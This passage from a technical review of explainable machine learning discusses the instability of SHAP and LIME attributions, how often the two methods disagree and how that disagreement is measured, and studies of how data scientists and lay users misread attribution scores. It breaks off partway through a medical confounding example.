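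Covert and Lee proved that the variance of an estimator closely related to KernelSHAP is inversely proportional to the number of sampled subsets, and their tests suggest the same for KernelSHAP itself. Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the typical error. They also found that, for the same number of model runs, estimates varied less when they paired each sampled subset with its opposite. For example, a draw that treats only income and age as known is followed by one that treats everything except income and age as known.

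Even exact calculations depend on the background data. The first section compared an applicant's income with two groups. Adding her credit history shows that the choice of group can also change how the features rank. She earns $60,000 and has 7 years of credit history. The model adds half a point for each $1,000 of income and 2 points for each year of history. Applicants overall average $40,000 and 5 years, while approved applicants average $55,000 and 9 years.

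| Background data | Income | Credit history | Her score minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 × 20 = +10 | 2 × 2 = +4 | +14 |
| Approved applicants | 0.5 × 5 = +2.5 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | −1.5 |

Her credit history counts in her favour in one row and against her in the other, where it is also the larger of the two attributions. Both rows are exact. Which group a lender should use to explain a refusal depends partly on the law.

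Randomly sampling background cases from the right group adds a further error. Suppose applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000. The average income of 100 randomly chosen applicants will typically miss the true average by about $2,000, which moves the income attribution by 1 point. Even an exact algorithm would therefore give income an attribution of about 8 to 12 points, depending on the sample. With 1,600 background cases, the typical error falls to a quarter of a point.

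Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters on real data. They kept each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time drawing a new sample of 100 background cases, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. One dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has 10 features and records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on their debts. For a neural network trained on it, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons, and it changed at least once across the five runs for 67.7 per cent of the 9,000 borrowers tested. KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every subset of 10 features, so the background samples must have caused most or all of this disagreement.

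With the same type of network, two runs disagreed about the top feature much less often on other datasets, in 4.4 per cent of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9 per cent on a diabetes dataset. Even on Give Me Some Credit, the attributions themselves changed little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of them were so small and close together that slight changes reordered them. Rankings could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

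The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, but the explanation for that prediction varied widely over five runs. The attribution for the existing credits feature ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and the feature's rank ranged from 2nd to 11th. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This case was unusual, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

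### How the data were prepared

Preparing data for a model involves deciding whether to record age in years or in bands, and how to group categories such as race. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how such choices affect SHAP explanations. They used 46,144 census records from Virginia and trained boosted trees to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

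Age had less influence on the explanations when it was grouped into a few broad bands, and its influence grew as the number of bands increased. For some people, its rank among the model's columns changed by as many as 20 places. There are more columns than original features because each category has its own column. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. For race, the researchers kept one group separate and merged all the others. Whichever group they kept separate, the average attribution for race fell, and race was the most important feature for far fewer people.

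These experiments trained a new model for each version of the data. A model that sees only broad age bands has less information about age and may use it less, in which case the lower attribution is correct. The results still show that an auditor can't interpret a score for age or race without knowing how the developer coded it.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared SHAP with LIME while holding the model fixed. The model was a random forest trained on 32,561 older census records to make the same kind of income prediction. After training it, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bin before passing the record to the forest. The six main versions had 3, 5 or 10 bins, which either covered equal numbers of years or held roughly equal numbers of people.

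Patel explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people in nine versions of the data, including the original. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times per person and version, producing 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations. Patel turned off LIME's default binning, which would have put ages into bins even in the original version.

Both methods vary from run to run, so Patel first measured that noise by repeatedly explaining the original data with new random seeds. The attribution for age typically changed by 0.0003 between SHAP runs and by 0.002 between LIME runs. The table shows the change caused by binning, first as a multiple of each method's noise and then as a share of all the attributions in an explanation.

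| Age bins | SHAP: multiple of noise | LIME: multiple of noise | SHAP: share | LIME: share | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.16% | 1.15% | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.92% | 0.26% | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.31% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.54% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.01% | 0.33% | 3.3% |
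| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

Binning the data changed SHAP's explanations more than LIME's in every version, by a factor of 3 to 14 when measured as a share. SHAP's changes always exceeded its noise, the variation between repeated runs, while LIME's clearly did so only with three bins. LIME's noise was 2.5 to 4.6 times as large as SHAP's. Binning may still have affected LIME where the change was smaller than the noise, because Patel used the same random draws for the binned and original data, but different draws to measure the noise.

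SHAP's larger response may not be a fault. Sorting ages into three bins of equal width assigns everyone under about 41 an age of 29.2. Patel proved that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the attributions it would give for a person of that age, using background cases with ages rounded the same way. If the forest treats a 20-year-old and a 29-year-old differently, the attribution ought to change. SHAP's scores must also add up to the new prediction, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb a shift in the prediction. LIME may also have missed some of the change because it fits a straight line through a function that now rises in steps. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

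The forest's predictions barely changed. Its ability to rank high earners above low earners, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. But 45 to 94 per cent of people, depending on the version, kept the same predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by more than nearly all of the differences due to noise. A developer who checks only accuracy after changing the data would miss the change in explanations.

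The top three features, however, typically stayed the same. The reverse happened on Give Me Some Credit, where the scores were steady but the ranking changed. People who read only the ranking therefore need a different stability check from people who read the scores. Patel's estimate of SHAP's noise covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model. It may also be low for ordinary use, because the study appears to have kept the same 40 background cases in every run.

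### What greater stability costs

A larger sample can reduce random variation, but KernelSHAP's computation grows with both the number of subsets and the number of background cases. With 1,024 subsets, one explanation needs about 100,000 model outputs for 100 background cases and 1.6 million for 1,600. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, this increase in background cases cut the share of comparisons with different top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. Even with 100 background cases, explaining the results for 9,000 borrowers took Hwang, Lee and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

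*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger background samples made scores and rankings more stable. Yuan, Liu and colleagues recommend running a trial with about 100 cases to estimate the computation needed, then using as much background data as possible, perhaps the whole training set. Covert and Lee's version of KernelSHAP can estimate its error and stop when that error is small enough, so the user doesn't have to guess how many subsets to sample.

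Repeated runs take several times as much computation as one run, but they show which features the user can rely on. Hwang, Lee and colleagues want analysts to report the range of scores and ranks over several runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses 50 runs per case to estimate how each feature's score is distributed. That is practical for a research test on 50 cases, but much less so for every customer of a bank. Fixing the random seed takes no extra computation and makes every run identical, but it only hides the variation.

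Another option is to attach an uncertainty interval to each score, as BayesLIME and BayesSHAP do (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*). They might give a 95 per cent chance that income's score lies between 8 and 12, and they also estimate how many perturbed inputs the user needs for a narrower interval. If the intervals for two features overlap heavily, their order is uncertain. But each interval only describes uncertainty under the chosen settings, so in the example with two comparison groups, the intervals around income's scores of 10 and 2.5 could both be very narrow.

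Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a broader measure in February 2026. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, harmless changes. These changes include slight noise in the input, a nearly duplicate feature, a minor update to the model and a mild shift in the data. An explanation that never changes scores 1, and an average distance of 1 gives 0.5. The user has to compute new explanations for each kind of change. Unless she first puts the attributions on a common scale, the result also depends on their units. An average distance of 3 points on a 100-point credit score gives an index of 0.25, but the same distance written as 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives 0.97.

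Sengupta and colleagues do not intend the index to replace tests of whether an explanation is correct. A method that gave every applicant the same scores, whatever the model did, would get a perfect 1. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that LIME's explanations can be consistent from run to run and still approximate the model poorly. One variant they discuss is stable because it uses only real training cases instead of random draws, but it can approximate the model badly where there are few such cases.

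Hwang, Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with a common shortcut for SHAP, which uses K-means clustering to condense the training data into a small set of typical cases. The explanations hardly varied between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with only 6 per cent for random samples of the same size. The condensed cases form a different comparison group from the full data, so SHAP consistently calculates a different quantity.

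## LIME and SHAP in disagreement, and how data scientists choose

Larger samples and careful settings make LIME and SHAP each more stable, but the two methods still often give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examined how often this happens and what people do about it.

Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or similar methods daily. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited participants through company groups and mailing lists devoted to explainable machine learning, so these figures may not hold for data scientists in general.

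The interviewees were bothered when two explanations had different top features (21 people), gave features opposite signs (19), ranked the top features in a different order (18), or reversed the order of two features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. They didn't mind that the numbers differed, and all but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

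### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose LIME and SHAP rank four features for one loan applicant as follows, with the sign of each score in brackets:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit history (+) | Credit history (−) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Debts (−) |
| 3 | Debts (−) | Income (+) |
| 4 | Age (+) | Age (+) |

Four of the measures use only the top features (here, the top three), while the other two use every feature the analyst is interested in (here, all four).

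| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that have the same order | 5/6 |
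| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which for $n$ features whose ranks differ by $d_i$ is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

So the same two explanations agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues treat a disagreement as more than trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. By that standard, this pair's disagreement is more than trivial on three of the six measures.

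Rank agreement is especially strict. It falls to zero if one method puts a new feature at the top and moves all the others down a place, even though the rest of the order is the same. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for near misses, which would score this pair at 0.78 instead of 0.33. They found somewhat more agreement with such measures.

### Tables, text and images

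The experiments covered four datasets and six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's gradient (the slope of its output with respect to each feature). Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations mostly stopped changing, so random variation between runs explains little of what they found.

On tabular data the methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five features and this version of COMPAS has only seven, so even two random rankings would share 71 per cent of their top five on average. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and it was at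 least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

The methods agreed less on text. For a model that sorted news items by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words had the same rank. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

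On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. Both methods scored the same patches, which came from existing maps of the objects in 1,449 photographs. They agreed much less on text, even though on both kinds of data the two methods differ mainly in how they weight the perturbed inputs. The number of features probably explains part of this gap, since a map of objects usually divides a photograph into only a few regions.

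*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) is one of two studies of financial data that give figures for LIME and SHAP alone. Each explanation of a transaction listed six features, and LIME and SHAP shared 41 per cent of them, or about two and a half. LIME's explanations also varied little from case to case, with one feature appearing in 89.7 per cent of them.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP's and LIME's average feature rankings for a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the model had only 17 input columns, so two random top tens would share about six. They agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight features, which is not clearly better than chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Some of the difference may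 come from the choice of applicants, because the SHAP ranking used 100 of them and the LIME ranking used 50.

### Which explanation people choose

Krishna and colleagues then surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also been interviewed, so the survey is not an independent check on the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network. The researchers had picked cases with strong disagreement, but participants still described the two explanations as mostly or completely in agreement in 32 per cent of their answers.

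People who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38 per cent of cases they answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient times Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope, in only 7 per cent.

The most common reason for choosing a method, at 33 per cent of reasons, was that it was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or its more recent publication. Another 32 per cent were that its explanation fitted the person's intuition better, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. A quarter of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP were that the person knew it better.

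None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for errors, because the features a faulty model uses may seem absurd. In the wolf and husky experiment, an analyst who expected the classifier to use the animals' features could have rejected the correct explanation, which highlighted the snow.

### The figure of 86 per cent

The best-known number from the survey is that 86 per cent of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve disagreements. It rests on 14 people. Of the 25, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, 19 of those answered the questions about their own practice, and 14 of the 19 said they encountered disagreements. Their answers about what they did next were:

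| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference or rule of thumb | 7 | 50% |
| No clear way to decide | 5 | 36% |
| Some other measure, such as fidelity | 2 | 14% |

The 86 per cent figure is the sum of the first two rows, or 12 of 14 people. Krishna and colleagues describe it as a share of the survey's participants, but the survey had 25 participants, and 12 is 48 per cent of them. Even if the 14 were a random sample of data scientists who encounter disagreements, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 96 per cent.

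The figure also combines people who had a rule with people who had none, and some rules were better than others. Some respondents chose a method for its theoretical results, which can be a good reason if the theory matches the question. Others chose one because the software was easy to install or well documented. The survey is good evidence that some experienced users had no sound way to choose, but weak evidence of how many there were.

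### When both explanations are right

LIME and SHAP can give different explanations without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME's raw coefficient is a slope, the change in the model's output per unit of a feature, while a SHAP score is the amount a feature's value moves the prediction away from the average prediction. In a linear model, the SHAP score equals the slope times the feature's distance from its average. For example, if the model is $f(x)=3x$ and $x$ has its average value, LIME's raw coefficient is 3 and the SHAP score is 0.

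The LIME software bins features by default, so it does not normally report the raw slope. Patel points out that with binning turned off, it reports the slope per standard deviation of the training data. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 2, a raw slope of 3 becomes a coefficient of 6.

With more than one feature, the difference can reverse a ranking. Take the linear loan model from the previous section again, with half a point per $1,000 of income and 2 points per year of credit history. Applicants average $40,000 and 5 years, with standard deviations of $20,000 and 3 years. For an applicant with $44,000 and 1 year, the two methods give:

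| Feature | LIME, binning off | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +10 | +2 |
| Credit history | +6 | −8 |

LIME ranks income first and gives both features a positive value, while SHAP ranks credit history first and gives it a negative value. The rank agreement is zero, but both columns describe the model exactly. LIME's value for credit history is positive because a longer history would raise her score, and SHAP's is negative because her short history is the main reason her score is below average. The interviewee who saw a bankruptcy counted both ways may have seen this kind of difference.

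The gradient methods in Krishna and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad, which both compute slopes, agreed strongly with each other. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients also agreed strongly with each other. Both compute contributions, by multiplying slopes by a feature's value or its distance from a reference case. Disagreement was consistently greater when a slope method was paired with a contribution method.

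This defence doesn't cover two estimates of the same quantity, such as two KernelSHAP runs with the same background data, where a difference does mean error. It also helps only users who know which quantity they are looking at, and the agreement measures cannot distinguish legitimate differences from mistakes. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the value function, the reference case and how a method perturbs its inputs.

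*GRANITE* (2026) tries to reduce disagreement from two of these sources, how methods fill in missing features and how they handle interactions between features. It divides the data into regions where the explanations agree. For example, if income raised the score only for salaried applicants, methods might divide that effect differently between income and job type. Among salaried applicants alone, job type would not vary, so the whole effect would belong to income. Such a split would not reconcile a slope with a contribution, since those differ even for $f(x)=3x$.

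### Choosing by purpose or by test

Krishna and colleagues advise people to decide what they want from an explanation and then choose the method that best provides it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) developed this idea in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* for one purpose, imitating the model near a case. They showed that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods all fit a simple model to the complex one but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error.

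Under their "no free lunch" theorem, no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is simple. A linear explanation may fit well near the applicant, but in some other neighbourhood its largest error will be at least as big as the largest error of the best possible linear model over all inputs. Suppose a score rises with income up to $50,000 and is flat after that. For someone earning $48,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives a steep slope and a wide one gives a gentler slope. Which slope is correct depends on how large a change in income someone has in mind.

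Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing a method, which is that when the model is linear, the method should be able to return that model. For $f(x)=3x$ it should return 3, so a SHAP score of 0 fails. LIME's usual rows of ones and zeros do not properly imitate a model with continuous inputs either, but a version of LIME that makes small continuous changes would pass. This is a good reason to prefer that version for questions about small changes. When an applicant asks a lender why her score is below average, however, the relevant number is the contribution, so the test gives the lender no reason to prefer that version.

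The two survey respondents who mentioned fidelity wanted a numerical test instead, but one is hard to devise. LIME's fidelity is usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's nearby outputs that the simple model reproduces. In Patel's census experiment, the median $R^2$ was only 0.545 on the original data, and a fifth of the explanations were below 0.5. With LIME's default binning, the median rose to about 0.62. SHAP's scores always added up to the right total, but its local accuracy property guarantees that, and neither result is enough to choose between the methods.

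A common alternative is to remove the features an explanation ranks highly and see how much the prediction changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, says that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. According to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, the variety of tests available still leaves users unclear on how to proceed. A data scientist who uses them to settle a disagreement between explanations may still have to decide which test to use.

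*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares methods by averaging each feature's SHAP or LIME scores within bins to form a curve, then evaluating the predictor that the curves produce. The interventional and path-dependent forms of TreeSHAP scored almost the same, with 0.814 and 0.813 on one family of tree models and 0.857 and 0.859 on another. The curves average over many cases, so the choice between the two forms can still matter for an individual.

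*How can I choose an explainer?* favours testing explanations in the task they are meant to support. This is the most direct test of usefulness, but it takes people's time and the result may not apply to other tasks.

### Whether to average the methods

Many researchers combine explanations instead of choosing between them. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) develops ways to do this that make the result simpler or less sensitive to small changes in the input. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of fairness, takes a weighted average of SHAP and LIME scores as a "stabilizing mechanism".

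The usual argument for averaging comes from prediction. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) says that an average can never be worse than the average of the models that go into it. For squared error this is true. If $a$ and $b$ are two estimates of a true value $t$, then

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-t\right)^2=\frac{(a-t)^2+(b-t)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

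The last term is never positive, so the average has at most the mean error of the two estimates. But the formula assumes a single true value $t$, and LIME and SHAP estimate different quantities. For $f(x)=3x$ with $x$ at its average, LIME gives the slope, 3, and SHAP gives the contribution, 0, so averaging them gives 1.5, which is neither. The argument holds for repeated runs of one method with the same settings, because those results scatter around a common value.

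Because the methods use different scales, the analyst also has to rescale the scores before averaging, and her choice of scale can decide the result. Here are three ways to combine the scores of the applicant with $44,000 and one year of credit history:

| Method of combining | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total size of each method's scores, keep signs, average | +0.41 | −0.21 |
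| The same, but ignore signs | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Ignore signs, rescale so the smallest score is 0 and the largest is 1, average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Income comes first, second or equal. *MESD* divides the scores as in the first row, and Pratama and Tseng used the rescaling in the last row for their credit model. They concluded that when two rankings differ in order, the average is a product of the rescaling, not a consensus. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* rescales each method's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This puts the methods on a common scale but can change the signs of the scores. Even if every feature raised the prediction, some would end up with negative scores.

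More elaborate schemes avoid some of these problems. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights by optimization, and in one image example it kept only the two sparsest of several LIME explanations. The improvement is only as meaningful as the quality measure being optimized. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages rankings from three methods for neural networks and penalizes features whose sign the methods disagree on, so the result at least reflects disagreement that a plain average would hide.

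Plain averaging of LIME and SHAP scores is therefore hard to justify. Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the sets of top features instead, keeping either the features that both methods list or all those that appear in either list, with equal weight. The longer list is safer for an auditor looking for problems. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, models disguised to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a feature such as race could appear in only one list. Keeping only the shared features would have removed it.

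## How analysts and researchers misread the scores

Scores from any method help only if the analyst reads them correctly. Data scientists should be better at this than most people. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists read the scores, using data that contained deliberate mistakes.

### Planted faults that data scientists missed

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise that used 1994 US census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Eleven people explored the data and the model. Five used the SHAP software on boosted trees, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Everyone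 had a printed tutorial and answered questions that pointed towards each problem.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Sorted weekly working hours into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
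| Outdated data | Asked if the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

A data scientist could answer the last two questions largely from general knowledge. The other four problems required noticing something odd, and participants did so only 11 times out of 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet on average they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Their score on a standard trust questionnaire barely changed, from 3.7 before they used the tools to 3.9 afterwards.

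After the ages were altered, so many high earners were listed as 38 that the model's predictions jumped at that age. One GAM user saw the jump, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided it made sense. A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found the same pattern, and concluded, "All's good!" This check could not have revealed the problem, because the averages came from the same altered records. The explanation described the model correctly, and the jump was a clue that the data was faulty.

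Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw ordinary GAM or SHAP plots. The rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations. They did not express suspicion more often, and they rated the model as equally ready for use. Across all groups, only 18.3 per cent rated its readiness as low, and another 14.2 per cent were neutral.

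The survey also asked what the scores in a plot of a single prediction represented. Only 5.6 per cent of participants explained this accurately, and 16.4 per cent gave a partly accurate answer. A further 23.4 per cent just repeated the label on the axis, and 54.6 per cent did not understand the plot at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. Defining a score is harder than reading a chart, so these figures may understate how well people understood the plot. But SHAP users did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about the charts too, and found the task more demanding. The two groups saw different models and different charts, so the mathematics of SHAP may not be the cause.

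Nobody in the survey worked without an explanation. It therefore leaves open whether people would have done better or worse without the plots.

### Does SHAP help people catch wrong predictions?

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, did make that comparison. They studied a task common in fraud detection, deciding whether a model's alert is justified. In their version, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that someone earned more than $50,000. They saw each case first with only the model's confidence score, then again with a SHAP explanation, and could change their answer.

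The students were right 59 per cent of the time without SHAP and 61 per cent with it. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, and ruled out a gap of five percentage points or more. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. The students reported almost the same mental effort with and without the explanations.

A second experiment, with 57 people, used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. Most participants were graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or multiplied them by 2.6.

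The explanations changed people's reasoning. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw no SHAP scores. However, paying attention to a feature doesn't necessarily make a judgement more accurate. SHAP can show that absences pushed a prediction up, but the user still needs information that isn't in the model to decide whether they deserved so much weight.

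Students may not behave like professionals, and these studies are now old. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. The cases came from five datasets, including one of real financial transactions. Each case appeared either without an explanation or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The versions differed in how they filled in unknown features but shared the same screen layout.

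The table gives odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a value of 1 means the odds are the same as with no explanation. For clarity, it means the rating is average among the explanations.

| Source of values for unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
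| Real cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values likely given the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a chosen prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the figures for correct decisions differs reliably from 1. The highest, 1.19, would raise an analyst's accuracy from 80 to about 83 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so either a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. Accuracy depended much more on how far the model's own score was from the truth.

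Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, while two others hardly changed confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues still call the increase consistent. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The results fit that concern, though people can become more confident without following the model more often.

Explanations have helped in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive text. They hardly helped when the task was to tell whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people did not already know. The explanations in Weerts and colleagues' first experiment may also have added little,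 since the students could already see all five features and the model's confidence score.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Many evaluations ask people for their opinion of an explanation. *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a model that searches developers' issue reports for costly shortcuts in software design. Software experts found both methods useful and generally preferred LIME, which they considered clearer and easier to use. Their preference is a good reason to expect that experts would be willing to use LIME, but it is not evidence that they would catch more of the model's mistakes with it.

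In the fraud study, people rated the version that drew each feature separately as the clearest, but no version made their decisions reliably more accurate. Computational tests were also a poor guide to what people found clear. The version that filled in zeros did best on a test that removes the top-ranked features and measures how uncertain the model becomes, yet people found it the most confusing of the eight. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

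People's sense of their own understanding can be just as misleading. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The researchers had invented the sorting rule, so they knew which part of each graph mattered. Each group saw a highlighted region that overlapped with the correct one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

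Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately when the highlights were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were 100 per cent correct, so errors in an explanation matter. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, and performance at 55 per cent was no worse than at 70. But even with perfect highlights, only some people predicted well above chance. A few predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

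Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only in the group with perfect highlights. In practice, users rarely know how correct an explanation is, so they can't tell whether they have understood it as well as they think. The highlights only imitated an attribution method's output and had no positive or negative scores, so the exact thresholds may not apply to SHAP or LIME.

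In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. When the scores were signed, everyone added up the bars for each side or just looked at the largest ones. Adding the bars works for SHAP because its attributions sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. But a student can do the addition without learning how alcohol or acidity affects the prediction, so success at this task may not show that she understands the model.

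Students who saw the size of each score but not its sign used a wider range of strategies. Some looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine itself. One concluded that the answer was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol. This rule is unreliable because a feature can be important for either answer, depending on its value. Others became confused, ignored the explanation and went back to guessing from a few features.

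### When a score about the model becomes a claim about the world

Business researchers, like other scientists, often use attributions to learn about the world, such as how price relates to sales. A review of business research, first posted in 2024 and later expanded, found 181 papers that made substantive use of these methods. SHAP appeared in 94 per cent and LIME in 13 per cent.

A medical example shows the danger. Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a lung infection, which raises their chance of a hospital stay from 10 to 60 per cent. Coughing has no effect on that chance, but 80 per cent of infected patients cough, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The clinic records who coughs but not who is infected.

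| Patients | Number | Infected | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coughing | 200 | 160 | 100 (50%) |
| Not coughing | 800 | 40 | 100 (12.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 (20%) |

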